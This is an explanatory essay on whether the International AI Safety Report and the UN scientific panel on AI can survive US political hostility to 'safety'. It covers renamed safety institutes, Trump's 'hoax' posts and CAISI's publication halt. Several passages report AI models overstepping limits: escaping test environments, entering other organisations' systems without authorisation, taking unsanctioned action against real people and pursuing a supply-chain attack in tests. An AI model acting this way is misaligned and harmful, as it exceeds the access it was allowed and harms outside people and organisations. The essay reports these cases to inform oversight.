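# Can International AI Risk Assessments Survive Political Hostility to "Safety"?

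## What are the international AI risk assessments, and what would it mean for them to last?

Governments learn about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from company announcements, academic papers, their own agencies and the press. Since 2023 they have set up two international bodies to review that material and judge what it shows. One produces the International AI Safety Report, which the United Kingdom commissioned. The other is the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. Since 2025 the United States government has withdrawn its backing from this kind of work, the United Kingdom and the United States have renamed their AI safety institutes, and critics have dismissed people who think advanced AI could cause catastrophe as "doomers". Whether the assessments can last in this climate depends partly on what "last" means.

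An assessment is a government-mandated report in which experts review existing research rather than run their own experiments. They judge which findings have held up, where specialists disagree and how much confidence the evidence deserves. A single study cannot do that, because it answers one question by one method and doesn't show whether other researchers got the same result. A company's report on its own model is limited in a different way, since the company chooses what to test and what to publish. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) pointed to strong commercial and geopolitical incentives for developers to present their systems' risks conservatively.

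Unlike regulators, assessors cannot make rules or punish firms that break them. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the UN's scientific panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy", and the same is true of the other assessments described below. These assessments influence governments only to the extent that officials read and believe them.

### The bodies

The International AI Safety Report dates from the summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 29 countries, including the United States and China, agreed there to support a report on "frontier AI", the most capable models of the time. The summit chair's statement, which the UK government published as *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), set the mandate. The report would summarise existing research without producing new material or making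 policy or regulatory recommendations, and the UK would supply the secretariat. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the work. He is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

The arrangement was provisional from the start, with an initial mandate of one year (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, 2024). The UK has since agreed to keep the secretariat until the participating countries settle on a suitable long-term international home, according to the page accompanying the first full edition, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

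As Chair, Bengio has final authority over the text. The rules for the first report, in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), gave the Chair the final decision on the scope, the choice of writers and the content, "including wording in the final version". Each country at Bletchley could nominate one representative to an Expert Advisory Panel, which was to meet at least twice and comment on drafts, but the rules gave no government the power to delete text. If panel members could not agree, the Chair decided. A member who still objected could have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix. Pouget and colleagues recount that the Irish representative did this in the interim version, complaining that the general tone was "excessively negative".

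More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Outside specialists read early drafts. The advisory panel then commented on a consolidated draft, as did civil society organisations, a group of senior researchers, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The writers chose which comments to adopt, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state that the writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content. The writers also narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped the first edition's treatment of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. They were independent of governments, but much of the administration was done inside the UK government, whose AI Security Institute staffed the secretariat together with Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded.

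The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader subject and a more formal mandate. The General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), 40 experts serve in a personal capacity for three years, with no more than two from the same country or employer. They must give the Assembly one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, excluding military uses. The Secretary-General chose the 40 from more than 2,600 applications, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. In March they elected as co-chairs Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, and Bengio, who has now led both assessments. The United Nations says the panel's findings do not need its approval. The panel's first publication, its *Preliminary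 Report*, appeared on 1 July 2026. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities.

Both bodies borrow from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up in 1988. The IPCC has 195 member governments. Hundreds of scientists volunteer as authors, thousands more review the drafts, and the authors use a defined vocabulary to express how certain each finding is. The IPCC (2024) calls its assessments "policy-relevant but not policy prescriptive", meaning that authors may set out what different policies would lead to but may not tell governments which to adopt. Governments have far more say over the wording than they do in the International AI Safety Report. Delegates go through each Summary for Policymakers line by line, in consultation with the scientists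 who drafted it, until the participating countries agree (IPCC, 2024). They accept the long underlying chapters without debating each line.

The National Climate Assessment covers only the United States and is required by a 1990 statute. The executive branch must submit a scientific assessment to the President and Congress at least every four years. Under the statute, now in the U.S. Code, the assessment must discuss scientific uncertainties, analyse effects on matters such as agriculture, water and health, and project major trends for the next 25 to 100 years. The US Global Change Research Program, which spans 15 federal agencies, does the work. It has no central budget, since Congress funds each agency separately. Its coordinating office was small, with $8.1 million in the 2020 fiscal year and, in August 2022, three officials on loan from the agencies and 25 contractors, according to the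 Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP)* (2025).

AI safety institutes are government organisations that test AI models and study their risks. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* notes that they generally lack regulatory power. They matter here because assessors draw on their findings and because one of them runs a secretariat. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, and its American counterpart, also called the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By August 2024 ten countries and the European Union had committed to founding such institutes. They went on to form the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose *Mission Statement* describes it as a forum for building a common technical understanding of AI safety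 risks.

### What counts as lasting

An assessment is durable if it can keep its mandate, funding, authors, access to evidence, candour and readers when governments turn against it.

The mandate is the formal authority to exist and report. It can come from a law, a General Assembly resolution or a summit statement, which differ in how easily a government can undo them or let them lapse. The General Assembly will review the UN panel at its eighty-second session, in 2027, and has reserved the right to decide then whether the panel continues.

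Producing an assessment takes money, including for staff and contracts, and the authority to produce one does not guarantee funding. Under the resolution that created the UN panel, the Secretary-General must support it "within existing resources," and states, companies and foundations are invited to make voluntary contributions, which must be public.

An assessment also needs authors who are willing and free to take part, and a government can reduce the number who are, even in a body it does not control. American scientists have been prominent in writing and reviewing the IPCC's reports, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the federal climate programme supported US participation.

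Access to evidence is a bigger worry for people assessing AI than for climate scientists, who work largely from published research. Much of the newest information about AI models belongs to the companies that build them, and, as Pouget and colleagues observed, the process for the first International AI Safety Report had no way to take in proprietary or classified data. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) found in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel relied heavily on evidence from developers for its claims about what AI can do, even though it had warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. Assessors could therefore lose evidence without any government interfering with the assessment itself, if companies published less or a safety institute stopped testing for a particular danger.

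Candour means reporting what the evidence supports, including unwelcome findings, without overstating or understating it. It also means reporting disagreement among the authors. Tucker and colleagues criticised the UN panel for presenting a "smoothed broad consensus" among 40 experts who could hardly have agreed on everything. Candour is the hardest of the six to check from outside, because a sentence that an author softened under pressure can look the same as one that an author worded carefully.

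Finally, readers are the officials, legislators and others who take the findings into account when making decisions. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives its advisory panel members the task of promoting the findings in their own countries.

A hypothetical case shows why the last two need separate attention. Suppose a panel publishes a report every February, and the first edition presents good evidence that AI models can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. By the third year the evidence is stronger, but a minister in the host country has complained about scaremongering. The authors want the report to continue, so they write only that research on biological misuse is developing quickly. The report still comes out on time, with the same budget and the same number of authors. In the fourth year a new chair restores the plain statement, but the ministries that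 used to assign someone to read the report have stopped doing so. The panel has published all four editions, but its function failed in the third year because the report wasn't candid, and in the fourth because the ministries weren't reading it.

The closest definition in the earlier literature is narrower. When Pouget and colleagues compared possible permanent hosts for a report on advanced AI, one of their four criteria was "robustness", by which they meant operating without distortion from political and commercial disputes involving the host, its members or its funders. This criterion covers only the host, and a report could still lose its readers even if its host were fully protected from such disputes. They rated the network of AI safety institutes strong on robustness, though they noted that the institutes "remain government bodies". They gave only a mixed rating to both the Organisation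 for Economic Co-operation and Development and the International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies. The comparison dates from August 2024, before either the British or the American institute had changed its name.

Keeping one of the six may mean losing another. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says that too much government involvement can compromise the science, while complete isolation from governments can make it irrelevant to policymakers. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he treats the IPCC's elaborate procedures as one way of managing this. Governments find it harder to disown a summary after arguing over every line, but the arguing also gives them a chance to weaken it. Bengio's final say over the International AI Safety Report protects its candour but leaves governments with less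 of a stake in the result.

### Why climate, and how far the comparison goes

People who wanted an international assessment of AI had an obvious model in the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. In July 2023, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* made the case for a "Commission on Frontier AI" and named the IPCC as one possible model for it, along with the scientific bodies for biodiversity and the ozone layer. That October, *Proposal for an International Panel* (Suleyman, Cuéllar et al., 2023) made a similar suggestion. Its signatories included Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. The UK government said the principles it published for Bengio's report were inspired by the practice of bodies such as the IPCC.

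The second reason to look at climate has more to do with politics than with design. The AI assessments have existed for about three years, while the IPCC and the National Climate Assessment have lasted more than thirty, under both friendly and hostile governments, so their history shows which protections held. Some of the pressures look alike too. Participants in the workshop on AI risk modelling said that the IPCC's reliance on consensus had exposed it to governments with an interest in low estimates of risk, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* warns that a parallel structure for AI would face similar pressures.

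But AI and climate assessments differ greatly. Pouget and colleagues consider AI's effects harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more entangled in geopolitical rivalry. An IPCC cycle also takes five to seven years, longer than a US presidential term, whereas a president hostile to AI assessment would face a new edition every year. Annual editions create more occasions for a quarrel but lower the stakes of each one.

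For these reasons, a lesson from climate needs checking before anyone applies it to AI, and the result will differ between parts of durability. Lessons about money and authors probably carry over well, because cancelling a contract or dismissing staff stops work on a report whatever its subject. Lessons about evidence and wording are less certain to carry over. An IPCC author can base a cautious sentence on decades of published measurements that anyone may inspect, while an AI assessment's author may be writing about a model released last month, using test results that only its developer holds.

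## How did "safety" become a contested word in AI policy?

The word "safety" was uncontroversial when governments first met to discuss the most capable AI models, in November 2023. The UK called its meeting at Bletchley Park the AI Safety Summit. The United States and China both signed the closing declaration, which warned that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. By September 2026 the American president was calling that prospect a hoax.

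### From Bletchley to Delhi

The word "safety" began to lose prominence before Donald Trump returned to office. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the South Korean and British hosts added innovation and inclusivity to safety as themes. Sixteen companies still promised there to define the risks they would not accept and to hold back any model they could not keep within those limits. France then named the third meeting the AI Action Summit and placed safety under trust, one of its five themes. The other four were AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance.

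The Paris summit opened in February 2025, less than two weeks after the first full International AI Safety Report was published. US Vice President JD Vance told the audience that he had not come "to talk about AI safety", which he described as the title of the conference "a couple of years ago". His subject was "AI opportunity" (Meyer, 2025, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*). Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, warned that large companies might ask for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors, and promised that American AI would not become a tool of censorship. He acknowledged that some safety concerns remained, but he did not engage with the report's findings.

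About 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. It called for narrowing digital divides, making AI ethical, safe and trustworthy, paying attention to jobs and energy use, and strengthening international coordination. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. Meyer wrote that the American objection was ostensibly to excessive regulation, since the statement referred to international governance. Many observers thought the administration, which opposed diversity programmes, would have refused to sign anyway because of the language about inclusion. The British government cited "global governance" and national security, and its spokesman complained that the text did not deal adequately with the harder security questions.

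Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, both called the summit a missed opportunity. Bengio said that, given the science, leaders should take the risks much more seriously. Amodei thought the discussion was too slow to keep up with the technology.

India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the month of the report's second edition. It named the meeting the AI Impact Summit and chose the themes of people, planet and progress, which put more emphasis on what developing countries might gain from AI. The United States signed the declaration this time, but the text relied on voluntary cooperation and so committed governments to very little. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told delegates that the administration rejected global governance of AI. The signature does not show that the administration had become more supportive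 of the assessments.

At home, the administration preferred other words to "safety". *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), a December 2025 executive order, opens by linking American leadership in AI to "national and economic security and dominance". The title of a June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), uses "security" where a Bletchley document would have used "safety". By then, the British and American testing institutes had also dropped "safety" from their names.

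### The "hoax" posts and a divided White House

Trump himself dismissed fears of human extinction from AI in September 2026. OpenAI had recently disclosed that experimental models had escaped their test environments and attacked another company's site. A researcher, Jacob Coxon, then resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". When reporters asked Trump whether he had concerns that AI might cause human extinction, he said, "No, I don't have any," according to *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026). Two days later Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk then did the same.

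Trump answered on 14 September with six posts on his Truth Social network. He wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX", in a post quoted in AP's *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ claims ‘conspiracy’ against AI, data centers* (2026). Another post, quoted in *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), an AFP report published by RTL Today, called the fear "even wilder" than "the Global Warming Scam". He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Trump therefore made the comparison with climate change himself, before any scholar applied it to the episode. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, noted that Trump also grouped AI fears with the Russia investigation and his impeachments.

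Trump's officials did not all agree with him. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) relays an account from The Atlantic that Susie Wiles, then chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent seemed open to regulation, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted the federal government to stay out of the way. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reports that senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails. Two weeks before the posts, Curi's *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) described the Commerce Department and the White House science office as competing for influence. A White House spokesperson called that "fake news".

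Much of this rests on unnamed sources, and people who talk to reporters about a rivalry usually belong to one side of it. But the accounts come from several newsrooms, and some of the details are specific. Curi reported that the White House had finished but not published a framework for reviewing some frontier models before release. In October, Curi wrote in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026) that a new task force would have to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Wiles, who had coordinated the agencies, later left her post, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*. Because of this division, the assessments may still have American readers. An official drafting a review process for new models needs some account of what those models can do, regardless of what the president has posted.

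### What the critics of "doomers" allege

The insult "doomer" covers several accusations that rest on different evidence, so an assessment may contain evidence against one but not another.

Some critics accuse safety advocates of making predictions that failed. Trump said in Ireland that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as Trump's AI czar and still advises him, had made a more careful version of the argument in August 2025. He wrote on X that the "doomer" story assumed a rapid take-off in which one model would improve itself and leave every rival behind, but that the leading companies' models had clustered at similar levels. OpenAI's earlier alarm over GPT-2 also helps his case. The company withheld the full model in February 2019 for fear of misuse, then released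 it that November after finding no strong evidence that anyone had misused the smaller versions.

These examples do not cover the forecasts now in dispute. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, said in September 2026 that it was "not unreasonable" to put the risk of human extinction from AI over the next ten years at 10%, Constantin reported. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making models pursue the goals their developers intend, put the risk above 10%. A few years without a catastrophe are little evidence against a 10% estimate, because even if the estimate is right, there is a 90% chance that no catastrophe will occur. This also makes such estimates very hard to check, as critics rightly complain. Warnings about nearer dangers have a better record. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026),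 Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation during testing. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents. None of these was a catastrophe, but they show that models sometimes get past the limits their developers set, a claim that an assessment can examine.

The accusation Sacks has pressed hardest is regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In December 2026 Axios's *AI leaders beg* reported that he had applied the same phrase to Amodei's newest proposals, which include mandatory testing and a waiting period before a much stronger model helps build its successor. The economic reasoning behind the charge is sound. A company with thousands of staff can absorb audit and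 paperwork costs that might put a start-up out of business, so the largest firms can benefit from regulation even though they also bear its costs. Sacks also challenges the labs to slow themselves down if they think AI is moving too fast. Basu reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson took up the argument.

Amodei replied in 2025 that Anthropic had supported a California law that exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. That answers the point about start-ups for that law, but not for every rule a lab might seek. A company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to rivals while the frontier advances anyway, which is an ordinary reason to want a rule that binds everyone. Trump's own posts also fit badly with Sacks's theory. RTL Today quotes him asking why AI firms would want regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", and rules that bankrupt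 the leading firms would not protect them from competition. The theory also doesn't explain people like Coxon, who gave up a job at a leading lab to make the warning.

A self-interested warning can still be true, so the motive mainly affects how far to trust the evidence. The charge of self-interest is relevant to the assessments because an assessor who relies on developers' tests could pass on an exaggerated danger as easily as an understated one. Independent testing would help with both problems.

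The claim that safety is a cover for censorship has a real basis, because people once used the word more broadly. Meyer noted that the UK's institute was at first partly interested in misinformation and bias, alongside weapons and loss of control. "AI safety" therefore did include questions about what a model should be allowed to say. Critics could also point to Google's Gemini, which produced racially diverse pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers before Google suspended its ability to generate images of people in February 2024. Google had adjusted the model's output for social reasons and got the history wrong. But the assessments now concentrate on risks that have nothing to do with political opinion, such as whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. The British institute dropped bias and free speech as subjects in February 2025, and the International AI Safety Report dropped bias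 from its 2026 edition. Trump later attacked the idea of an AI takeover, so dropping the disputed topics had evidently not protected the rest of the subject.

According to Constantin, Trump told reporters that losing the AI race to China would leave the United States "in a very bad position", and he put the American lead at about a year. If he is right, a six-month pause by American companies alone would use up half of that lead. This is a serious argument against a unilateral pause, but a much weaker one against an assessment, which slows nobody down, or an agreement that also binds China. Gold (2026) argued in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with the position of Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader. But Beijing evidently sees both a danger and a race. In the same month, China's minister of state security warned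 that AI endangered national security and called it "the main battleground for global technological competition", RTL Today reported. The argument from China also assumes that whoever builds the most advanced system will be able to control it, which the people raising the alarm dispute.

Criticism from the left came earlier and started from the opposite political instincts. In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on an earlier paper about the harms of language models replied that the letter focused on imaginary dangers. They wrote that the harms that mattered were already happening, through exploited workers, the mass taking of data and the concentration of power in a few companies. More than 100 organisations and individuals made a similar complaint before the Bletchley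 summit, writing to the British prime minister that it had shut out the communities and workers most affected by AI.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether fear of an AI catastrophe crowds out concern about present harms. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025, people who read news headlines about existential risk from AI became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about public opinion, but it does not settle what happens inside institutions, where staff and pages are limited. The critics have a stronger case there, since the British institute and the International AI Safety Report both kept the severe risks and dropped bias. Meanwhile, the political left has divided. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence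 and pause advanced development, Basu reported, which puts him closer to the people Gebru and Bender were criticising.

### A company accord and a change of name

Two weeks after the "hoax" posts, on 29 September 2026, Trump signed a safety agreement with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. As Mascellino describes it, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence asks companies that train frontier models to set up four layers of control:

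- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and any unintended access to outside systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the repairs

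Much of this resembles what a safety researcher might demand. Trump, who had called an AI takeover a hoax, signed a document about monitoring the alignment of AI models. But the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called it only "a start". The text does not rule out later laws. For outside assessors, the weakness is that the auditors' findings go to a committee of the company's own board, so the accord could produce a good deal of new evidence about frontier models that never reaches them.

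On the same day, Trump signed *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order that tells federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. Trump had tried out the name a week earlier in a speech to the United Nations, where he objected that "artificial" suggested something fake. He then held a poll on Truth Social, in which "super" beat "superior" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The order exempts existing rules, contracts and grants, and gives Kratsios 60 days to draft a definition for Congress.

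Federal agencies have mostly complied with Trump's rebrand of AI as "superintelligence", though unevenly. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes a State Department page that introduces a programme on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Trump has called people who still use that term "the enemy", but on 4 December he said the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

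Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field, and many of the gravest warnings about AI concern such a system. The order gives "Super Intelligence" the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, including a program that forecasts electricity demand. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has said that Congress will reserve the term for models that have reached or come close to the researchers' standard. Until one meaning prevails, assessors who want to warn American officials about superintelligence will first have to explain that they don't mean software the officials already use.

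## What changed when the British and American AI safety institutes were renamed?

Britain and the United States dropped "safety" from their institutes' names within four months of each other in 2025, but the two institutes then developed very differently. By late 2026 the British institute had a much larger technical staff than in its first year and was publishing several posts a month. The American institute had lost two directors in four months and had stopped publishing most of its findings about American models.

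### Britain: fewer subjects, more output

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, the same week that Britain declined to sign the Paris summit statement. He said the institute's work "won't change", but his department said the institute would no longer focus on "bias or freedom of speech", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Ten days later, in a statement published by UK Parliament as *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle argued that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on".

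That was true of most of the institute's testing, but its official remit did shrink. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded the institute in 2023, had said it would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" up to the most extreme. Its early testing, however, was close to Kyle's description. The first results it published, in May 2024, covered cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, models' ability to act as agents, and the strength of their safeguards.

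In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said the institute would work on risks including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office and told the institute to test models from any country, whether open or closed. He also cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. Kyle narrowed the institute's remit but used the report as a reason to keep loss of control within it.

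Critics objected on two grounds. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, told The Independent that the cut could leave a range of harms unaddressed, and pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK. Kyle answered that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through a competition that funds technical remedies and its work on AI assurance. Neither replaces a government laboratory that tests the newest models for bias, and Britain has since abolished the department. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, was more worried about the quality of the security testing than about the missing subjects. Khlaaf warned that superficial scrutiny "under the banner of security" could clear military systems before they were ready, and wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships.

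Much of what researchers used to call safety work has continued under the institute's new name. The AI Security Institute published about 70 posts between the change of name and the end of October 2026. None has a title about bias or discrimination, so the government did what it said it would. But the institute studied whether chatbots misinform voters, how conversational AI persuades people and why models flatter their users, subjects few people would call security. It also tested Anthropic's Claude models for misalignment, meaning a tendency to pursue goals their developers did not intend, and funded 60 projects on preventing it.

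It has also published findings that embarrassed it. In 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in one of its own routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October it published an analysis of why one model, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that others rely on. The institute could have protected its reputation by keeping this quiet, so the disclosure is better evidence of candour than reports about other people's failures.

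In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) described models completing a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a skilled person about 20 hours. The AI Security Institute then built a harder network, Zero Energy, which had been through a security review and had no deliberately planted way in, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). In results from 1 December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported.

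The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, but the conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The results are therefore weak evidence of what a member of the public could do with the released version. They still prompted Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to tell organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

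Money and staff made this output possible. The government gave the AI Security Institute £240 million in the June 2025 spending review, four months after it was renamed, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The institute says it has £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff (up from just over 30 in May 2024) and access to leading models before their release.

The British institute's leadership did move towards the security services. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director in 2025. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that he replaced the founding director, Oliver Ilott, who had been promoted within the department. MLex's *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* called the appointment a step "away from safety". But Jade Leung,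 the chief technology officer, and Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, who had both joined before the name changed, stayed on, and the institute's research on misalignment continued after Beaumont arrived.

### The United States: a similar remit, then silence

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced the American change on 3 June 2025 in much more hostile terms, complaining of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". The duties listed in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) were more ordinary. CAISI would stay within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, where it would act as industry's main contact in government, help develop voluntary standards and evaluate capabilities that might threaten national security.

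Two of CAISI's instructions matter to anyone who relies on its evidence. The first was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This wording favours dangers that testers can already measure, such as a model writing working attack code, over those that nobody can demonstrate in the same way, such as a future model escaping human control. The second was to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which gave a scientific body a diplomatic position to defend.

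Some supporters of AI safeguards were pleased all the same. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement released by MacKenzie, quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcoming the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". He was right for most of a year. CAISI published evaluations of Chinese models, including one in which NIST judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be China's most capable model at its release but still behind the leading American models.

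CAISI's access to models also improved. On 5 May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those Anthropic and OpenAI had signed in 2024. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none.

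By then there was already trouble over who should run CAISI. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, as director. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department selected Chris Fall instead while Burns was still completing hiring formalities. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed Burns four days into the job, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. The accounts disagree about whether Burns had started, but neither attributes his departure to anything CAISI had found. Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned in July after about three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026).

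A bigger change came in June, when Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register, told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. NIST has only a consultative role. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) observed in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the order left unclear whether the new access would feed into CAISI's testing or run alongside it. The White House finished the framework for this scheme but had still not released it on 10 September, according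 to CBS News.

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed the story, said the instruction came amid fears that people would misuse advanced models for cyber-attacks or biological weapons. CAISI could keep testing internally.

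Some secrecy can be justified, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into systems could help an attacker. But a tester can withhold the working method and still publish a success rate, the test conditions and a judgement of how serious the result is, much as AISI did in December.

Members of both parties objected. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". His *CAISI Letter* (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers, and noted that CAISI had already exposed security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the removal of both directors and the block on reports. Khanna (2026) added that recent evaluations of Chinese models had left out findings on propaganda and censorship, even though the administration had told CAISI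 in its AI Action Plan to study both subjects and publish "as appropriate".

The halt was never complete. On 23 July CAISI and AISI issued a joint report on Kimi K3, another Moonshot model. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, against 28.5 for the most capable American models, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI also published an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. Both reports assessed a Chinese model against American ones. CAISI could therefore still publish some work on foreign competitors, though it had lost most of its freedom to publish about American companies.

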